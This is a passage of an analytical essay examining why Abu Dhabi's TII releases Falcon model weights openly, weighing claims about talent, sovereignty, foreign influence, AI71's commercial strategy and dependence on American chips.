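Even an accurate download count is a poor measure of how many people use a model. Malin (2025), in *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads*, reported that an image filter from Falcons AI, an unrelated company in the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah, had 50.8 million downloads on Hugging Face in 28 days. That is more than LabIndex gives for all Falcon models over several years. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that was widely discussed at the time, had 3.7 million in the same four weeks. Small tools accumulate downloads because software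 fetches them automatically and repeatedly. The 151 to 220 downloads that Cornelißen counted for each K2 Horizon model on its second day are likewise not a sound basis for judging it.

MBZUAI offers more specific evidence from its first K2 Think hackathon. Richard Morton, who runs the Institute of Foundation Models, told Fast Company ME that the event drew more than 3,000 applicants from over 50 countries. He also said the projects engaged over 500,000 "target users", but that term normally means the people a product is intended for, whether or not they have used it.

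Hacid was more cautious in the same article, which appeared almost three years after Falcon 40B. He saw tangible results in model performance, practical uses and community access, but said that widespread adoption and downstream innovation would take several more years.

Falcon's standing among open models has fallen a great deal since 2023, and in 2026 Abu Dhabi's strongest claim to a leading open model is K2 Horizon, from the university MBZUAI. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the largest K2 Horizon model 47 points on its general index, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). LabIndex lists Falcon H1R at 16. The comparison is unfair to Falcon H1R, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters, and Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time. But TII has no newer general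 model that would compete with the leading ones. The K2 team chose GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling as the open-weight rivals for its largest model, and did not include Falcon.

TII still does well with small models and in Arabic. In January 2026, the article on TII's site about its new models described Falcon-H1 Arabic as the top performer on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard. In November, according to Al Bayan, Hacid said that Falcon-Emirati had scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of the Emirati dialect that includes heritage and poetry, and ranked highly among the open Arabic and multilingual models in the comparison. Few foreign laboratories are trying to beat these results. TII may not have released the weights of these models, so it now seems able to earn some of its reputation without offering a public download.

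### Salaries, chips and the pull of open work

The clearest statement that release attracts talent came late, in the same November 2026 interview with the state news agency WAM. Hacid said that making models, tests and research available to the scientific community builds trust and draws talented people. This is plausible, since researchers like to publish and an engineer who has worked on a downloadable model can show it to anyone. Recruits may also already know the employer's tools.

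TII hired the people who built Falcon before the model existed, so their hiring can't show that releasing it attracts talent. Hacid moved to the Gulf in 2014, and Xing to Abu Dhabi in 2020. Any effect would have to appear in later hiring, which reports attribute mostly to other attractions.

In early 2025 the online magazine Worldcrunch described the UAE's AI sector as relying "exclusively on foreign brains". Hacid specialised in recruiting directly from French schools. A young engineer from Paris who had just joined TII called the move "a no-brainer" because French pay did not compare. Alessandro Borgogna, who oversees Abu Dhabi's agency for attracting foreign investment, did not include open models when he listed the parts of the strategy, which were advanced equipment, research laboratories, "dream living conditions" for foreign talent and funds for entrepreneurs.

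One engineer's remark is weak evidence that the release brought people in, and Borgogna's job is to promote Abu Dhabi to investors. Better evidence would be how many people applied to TII before and after May 2023, or how many turned down a similar salary at a laboratory that publishes nothing. TII has not published such figures. Pay and access to thousands of chips would also attract engineers to a closed laboratory, as they do in California.

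Releasing Falcon may still have helped at an earlier stage, by making TII's job offers credible. A graduate in Paris who had never heard of TII might ignore its offer of a generous salary, but reply once Falcon had topped a leaderboard. Openness can also help employees leave, because any rival looking for engineers who had trained a 180-billion-parameter model could find fourteen names on TII's 2023 paper.

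In 2024, a year after the release that was meant to help attract talent, Hacid told Analytics India Magazine that "getting the right people will always be a challenge". The Institute of Foundation Models has offices in Paris and Silicon Valley as well as Abu Dhabi, so it can hire researchers who don't want to move to the UAE.

Training Emiratis takes longer. A long-standing European investor in Dubai told Worldcrunch that the country would have to train a whole generation. Hacid told WAM that the UAE combines foreign expertise with real research responsibility for local talent, which people get by working in a laboratory. Emirati students can learn a lot from a downloaded Falcon model, but so can students in other countries.

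## Sovereignty, influence abroad and commercial returns

TII presents Falcon as a source of national independence, although an international team trained the largest Falcon model on Amazon's cloud. At a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2024, Hacid told Worldcrunch that Falcon allows the Emirates "to guarantee their digital sovereignty, and not to depend on foreign algorithms". He said the next aim was to spread this infrastructure throughout the region.

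### Two kinds of independence

Officials use "sovereignty" to mean two things. One, which Hacid meant when he spoke to Worldcrunch, is that the UAE should not have to rely on another country's models. A foreign company can raise its prices, change its model or withdraw it, perhaps because its own government tells it to. A country that can train its own models has some protection against this. But the UAE would have the same protection if TII had kept Falcon's weights private, so this is a reason to build Falcon but not to release it.

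Al Bannai usually talks about the independence of users. At the launch of AI71 in November 2023, he said that AI customers hand over their most sensitive data for analysis, and that he wanted to "bring back control to the owner of the data" (The National, *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company*). In 2024 he extended the idea to countries, telling TIME that they need a compelling open-source alternative to "proprietary AI from the large players". A ministry that wants to keep its files on its own machines needs the model's weights, so this kind of independence depends on their release.

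Hacid later told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that "openness is tied to a sovereign capability strategy." The magazine explained that openness lets governments, institutions and companies use AI without surrendering control over data or infrastructure. By that account, openness gives users independence but adds nothing to the UAE's own, even though "sovereign capability" sounds like something the UAE has.

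Public release matters most to governments that don't entirely trust the UAE. A ministry could also get the weights under a private contract, but with a public release it can test the model before talking to anyone in Abu Dhabi and keep its copy if relations worsen, subject to a use policy that TII can rewrite.

Those governments can get the same protection from any good open-weight model. Kazakhstan's KazLLM is based on Meta's Llama 3.1, according to ISSAI (2026), the Kazakh institute that developed it. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* reports that Ukraine is adapting Google's Gemma. The UAE could not count on this option when TII trained Falcon 40B, because Meta allowed only research use of its first LLaMA and nobody could be sure that better free models would follow. A country that only adapts others' models also depends on their developers continuing to release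 them.

### Al Olama's case for supplying other countries

Al Olama argued for influence abroad in a 2023 interview with Axios (*UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers*). He said the UAE wanted to supply countries that "are not able to develop AI solutions internally".

The reporter also wrote that Al Olama wanted the UAE to be the leading technology supplier to the Global South, competing with China's programme of digital projects abroad, the "Digital Silk Road". The reporter added that this might make it easier for the UAE to diverge from American foreign policy. Al Olama mentions neither China nor the United States in the quoted remarks, so the rivalry is the reporter's interpretation.

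He doesn't mention Falcon or free downloads here either. A government with few engineers gets little from the weights unless someone installs the model, adapts it to the local language and keeps it running. The UAE could charge for all of that work. Free weights would still help it find customers, since a government could try Falcon before signing a contract.

Al Olama spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 19 April 2024. The announcement, Atlantic Council's *UAE AI Minister Omar Al Olama on artificial intelligence* (2024), advertised a discussion of how the UAE would extend the benefits of AI to the Global South, particularly Africa. Steven Overly, who hosts the podcast POLITICO Tech, interviewed him and released the conversation there three days later as *One-on-one with the UAE's AI minister* (2024). In the takeaways published by the Atlantic Council, Al Olama compares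 Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 to a "marriage" and warns against excluding any party from global talks on AI, but he does not explain why TII gives Falcon away.

That June he said there would be "complete alignment" between the UAE and the United States on AI, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, an early 2025 report from CSIS, another Washington think tank. That remark fits poorly with the Axios reporter's idea of a UAE freer to act independently. Al Olama doesn't directly explain the Falcon releases in any of these published remarks. His clearest link to the project is an agreement his office signed with AI71 in November 2023, which was meant to help more people adopt AI71's products.

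### Serbia, São Paulo and Uzbekistan

ATRC made its own attempt to supply other governments in February 2024, when it signed memoranda of understanding with Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo during the World Governments Summit in Dubai. All three agreed to support or promote the use of Falcon and to encourage local organisations to join the new Falcon Foundation. ATRC used almost the same sentence about "exporting Falcon's capability" in each press release. It published no prices, deadlines or list of systems to be built.

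Serbia's minister, Mihailo Jovanović, sounded the most definite, saying in the announcement from ATRC (2024), "We are starting to use and apply Falcon open source models." According to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia, UAE sign memorandum of understanding in field of artificial intelligence*, Prime Minister Ana Brnabić compared Falcon to the American GPT and said that Serbia had signed so that scientific institutes, start-ups and others could use it. They could already use Falcon 40B, which had been free under Apache 2.0 since May 2023, but in the memorandum ATRC also promised its technical expertise.

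In ATRC's *São Paulo State signs landmark collaboration with UAE’s Advanced Technology Research Council* (2024), São Paulo official Caio Mário Paes de Andrade looked forward to integrating Falcon "seamlessly" into government services. Uzbekistan's minister for digital technologies, Sherzod Shermatov, made similar remarks in ATRC's *Uzbekistan partners with UAE’s Advanced Technology Research Council* (2024). He was more specific soon afterwards in New York, where he called open source "the way to go for developing countries". *Developing countries embrace open source AI* reports that he wanted to use Falcon to "leapfrog" towards an Uzbek model.

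By September 2024, TIME was describing the three memoranda as deals "to use its models". Later accounts of AI projects in the same places do not mention Falcon:

- **Serbia.** In April 2026 Jovanović, by then head of the government's IT office, signed a protocol to develop a national model for Serbian. UNDP's *Cooperation Protocol on the Development of a National Large Language Model* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would keep Serbia "independent of foreign systems and technologies". The AI institute that had co-signed the Falcon memorandum also signed the protocol.
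- **Uzbekistan.** Officials described plans for a national model in Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan to develop national AI language model to preserve cultural identity* (2025). In November 2025 Shermatov announced plans to work with the American chip company Nvidia on computing and training, according to IT Park Uzbekistan's *The Republic of Uzbekistan Launches Major AI Initiative with NVIDIA* (2025). The UAE is still involved in Uzbek AI through a training project called One Million AI Leaders, UzDaily reports.
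- **São Paulo.** In early 2025 the state's IT company was offering Google's Gemini, built into Gmail and Google Docs, in Prodesp's *Plataforma Colaborativa II Adicionais* (2025). Some agencies may have tried Falcon too, since a service catalogue doesn't list every experiment.

Serbia and Uzbekistan may still build their models on Falcon, because neither announcement names a base model. But Jovanović's reason for building a Serbian model is almost the same as Hacid's for building Falcon. An Uzbek official, Sarvar Sadullaev, told Kun.uz that some countries see the conqueror Amir Temur (Tamerlane) as a hero and others as a villain, and that a national model would give Uzbekistan's perspective. If the UAE persuades other governments that depending on foreign AI is dangerous, they also have a reason to depend less on the UAE.

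Governments that want a head start can also choose among free models. ISSAI says it chose Llama because Llama was among the strongest open architectures at the time. A free model therefore brings influence only while it is one of the best, and Falcon's larger models had fallen behind by the time these national projects began.

### How Falcon is supposed to earn money

ATRC's business plan relies on AI71's products, which are harder to copy than Falcon. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches new global AI company* calls this a hybrid business model.

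The plan starts with TII, which trains a general model with public money and releases the weights. Developers and companies can try the model without paying a licence fee. Some can't turn it into a working service themselves, or don't want to. AI71 sells them custom applications and ready-made products, beginning with LAW71 for lawyers, RAZI71 for medicine and ASK71 for education. For customers who won't send their data to a cloud, AI71 planned to work with the American company World Wide Technology to develop systems that run on the customers' own premises.

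AI71 also planned to train specialised models on data that competitors couldn't get, including government datasets. A hospital could download Falcon and fine-tune it on its own records, but it could not easily get the records of every other hospital in the country. A state-backed company might be able to get them, which would give the hospital a reason to pay for AI71's medical model even though the underlying general model was free.

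Releasing the weights helps AI71's sales by making Falcon familiar and by reassuring customers that they can keep the base model if they leave AI71. It also helps AI71's competitors, since any consultancy can build a legal assistant on Falcon without paying ATRC. AI71 could have sold the same products on top of a closed Falcon. The release therefore makes commercial sense only if the extra customers are worth more than the sales lost to competitors, and ATRC has published no figures that would show whether they are.

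AI71's first partners included Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement and Al Olama's office. If such bodies became its main customers, much of its income would be public money moving between parts of the state. Middle East AI News called adoption outside the UAE the "litmus test" of AI71's global ambitions.

Adoption within the UAE was slow at first. Worldcrunch reported in early 2025 that ministers and public companies had orders to integrate Falcon but seemed to be struggling to get past experiments. At M42, the Abu Dhabi health company sequencing the genomes of almost a million Emiratis, Falcon was only helping to optimise medical records. Albarah El Khani, an M42 executive, said such models were "still too general" for work as complex as analysing the genome data. His assessment supports the case for specialised models, but it also suggests that free general models had not yet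 brought the state much practical return.

### The promise and the private data

At AI71's launch, Al Bannai said the council was making "a firm commitment to perpetually open sourcing our Falcon AI models" while the company worked on "the deliberate commercialisation of our AI models", according to AGBI's *Abu Dhabi sets up business to leverage AI expertise*.

In 2024 he told TIME that everyone can scrape public data, but that "the real jewel is in the private data". According to the magazine, he thought the UAE had an advantage because it was prepared to train closed models for governments and companies on such data, including hospital records. He had already called the country's data "the fuel in the AI era" at the AI71 launch.

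The two statements are compatible if Falcon is the name of the general models and AI71 sells the specialised ones under other names. On that reading, Al Bannai's promise to give away the base models did not cover what AI71 adds to them. AI71 would also have good reason to keep a model trained on medical records private, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data.

But the promise is then weaker than it sounds, because ATRC decides which models to call Falcon and can keep the promise while holding back its most valuable work. The wording is also loose. Middle East AI News described a commitment to keep the 7B, 40B and 180B models "open access", but TII could not have recalled those weights anyway. A promise about all future Falcon models would be much stronger, but TII's licences cover only models already released and do not oblige it to release the next one.

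The Arabic models are a better test of whether TII kept its promise than AI71's products, because they carry the Falcon name. TII launched Falcon Arabic without downloadable weights in 2025 and introduced Falcon-Emirati through its chat service in 2026. Unless TII has since released the weights of both models, it has not kept the promise in the broad sense most listeners would have understood in 2023.

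Al Bannai said that control should return to "the owner of the data", but a medical record could be said to belong to the patient, the hospital or the state. If a state company trains a model on hospital records, the hospital may keep control while its patients have no say.

### American chips and American clouds

Amazon supplied the computers for training Falcon 180B, and TII also relies on it to distribute its models. According to Amazon (2025), several Falcon models were already available through its SageMaker service when TII and AI71 announced a wider collaboration with the company in May 2025. A bank that runs Falcon there relies on an American company's computers, although it does not send its data to TII.

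The UAE can't easily solve this by spending more, because the most advanced AI chips are American designs and the US government controls their export. Worldcrunch and CSIS describe what G42, which needs the same kind of chips as TII, has given up to get them. After American officials raised concerns about its links with China, G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments. One of its representatives told CSIS it had also scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although much of it had already lost value. In late 2024 the US government reportedly approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to a data centre in the UAE, but Microsoft was to operate it. A UAE government strategist told the CSIS researchers, "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S." The researchers had arranged some of their meetings through the UAE embassy.

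If the US government stopped chip exports to the UAE and Amazon stopped renting computers to TII, every Falcon model TII has already trained would still work on machines in the country, and no foreign company could switch it off. But TII would find it much harder to train a larger successor. So Hacid was right that Falcon frees the UAE from depending on foreign "algorithms", if he meant finished models. The UAE still depends on foreign hardware to train new ones. He seems to accept this, since he told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that sovereign AI and international collaboration are "converging imperatives". The magazine gave access to enough computing power as one reason for cooperation.

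Foreign users have the same problem. Uzbekistan can download Falcon without anyone's permission, but some of the Nvidia equipment it wants for industry and government is subject to American export rules. Small models ease the problem because they run on ordinary computers.

### Influence and image

Several reporters have concluded that Falcon is mainly a tool for gaining influence. Worldcrunch called its free release the start of a "strategy of influence" in Africa and the Middle East, and described business-class flights and a gala dinner for guests at TII's 2024 conference. Rest of World wrote that the UAE was turning oil profits into "digital influence", and Fast Company ME that it was carving out a "sphere of influence". These accounts don't contradict the official one much, since ATRC itself wrote of exporting Falcon's capability and Al Bannai said openly that he expected a gain in reputation.

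Al Khatib's *Beyond Techwashing*, an essay published by the AI Now Institute in 2024, makes the more serious accusation that the UAE uses "openness" and "transparency" as marketing terms, and that the language of the open-source movement hides an industry run by companies close to the state's security leadership. The essay cites the Falcon 180B licence as evidence, but it wrongly credits Falcon to G42, and it describes the limit on hosting as part of Apache 2.0, when TII had added that clause itself. The essay is still partly right about the language, since officials called Falcon 180B open source when its licence was not.

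TII says people can examine the models they download. In May 2023, Almazrouei said that releasing the weights promotes transparency and accountability, according to The National (2023). Hacid told Rest of World that partners could also adapt Falcon to local languages, education systems and cultures.

Open weights are a strong answer to fears of dependence on Abu Dhabi, because a government can keep using its copy of a model even if it stops dealing with the emirate. They are much weaker evidence against the criticism that the UAE releases models to improve its image, since a model that outsiders can inspect may still be good publicity.

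Releasing the weights only partly answers the worry that a state-made model might spread the state's views. Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can find a political slant by reading them. Researchers would have to ask the model many questions, on topics such as the war in Yemen, and compare its answers with those of other models. They could do much of that through a website, but having the weights lets them be sure that TII does not change the model between tests, and lets them retrain it if they dislike the answers. To find out where a slant came from, they would also need the training data, and TII has published only part of it.
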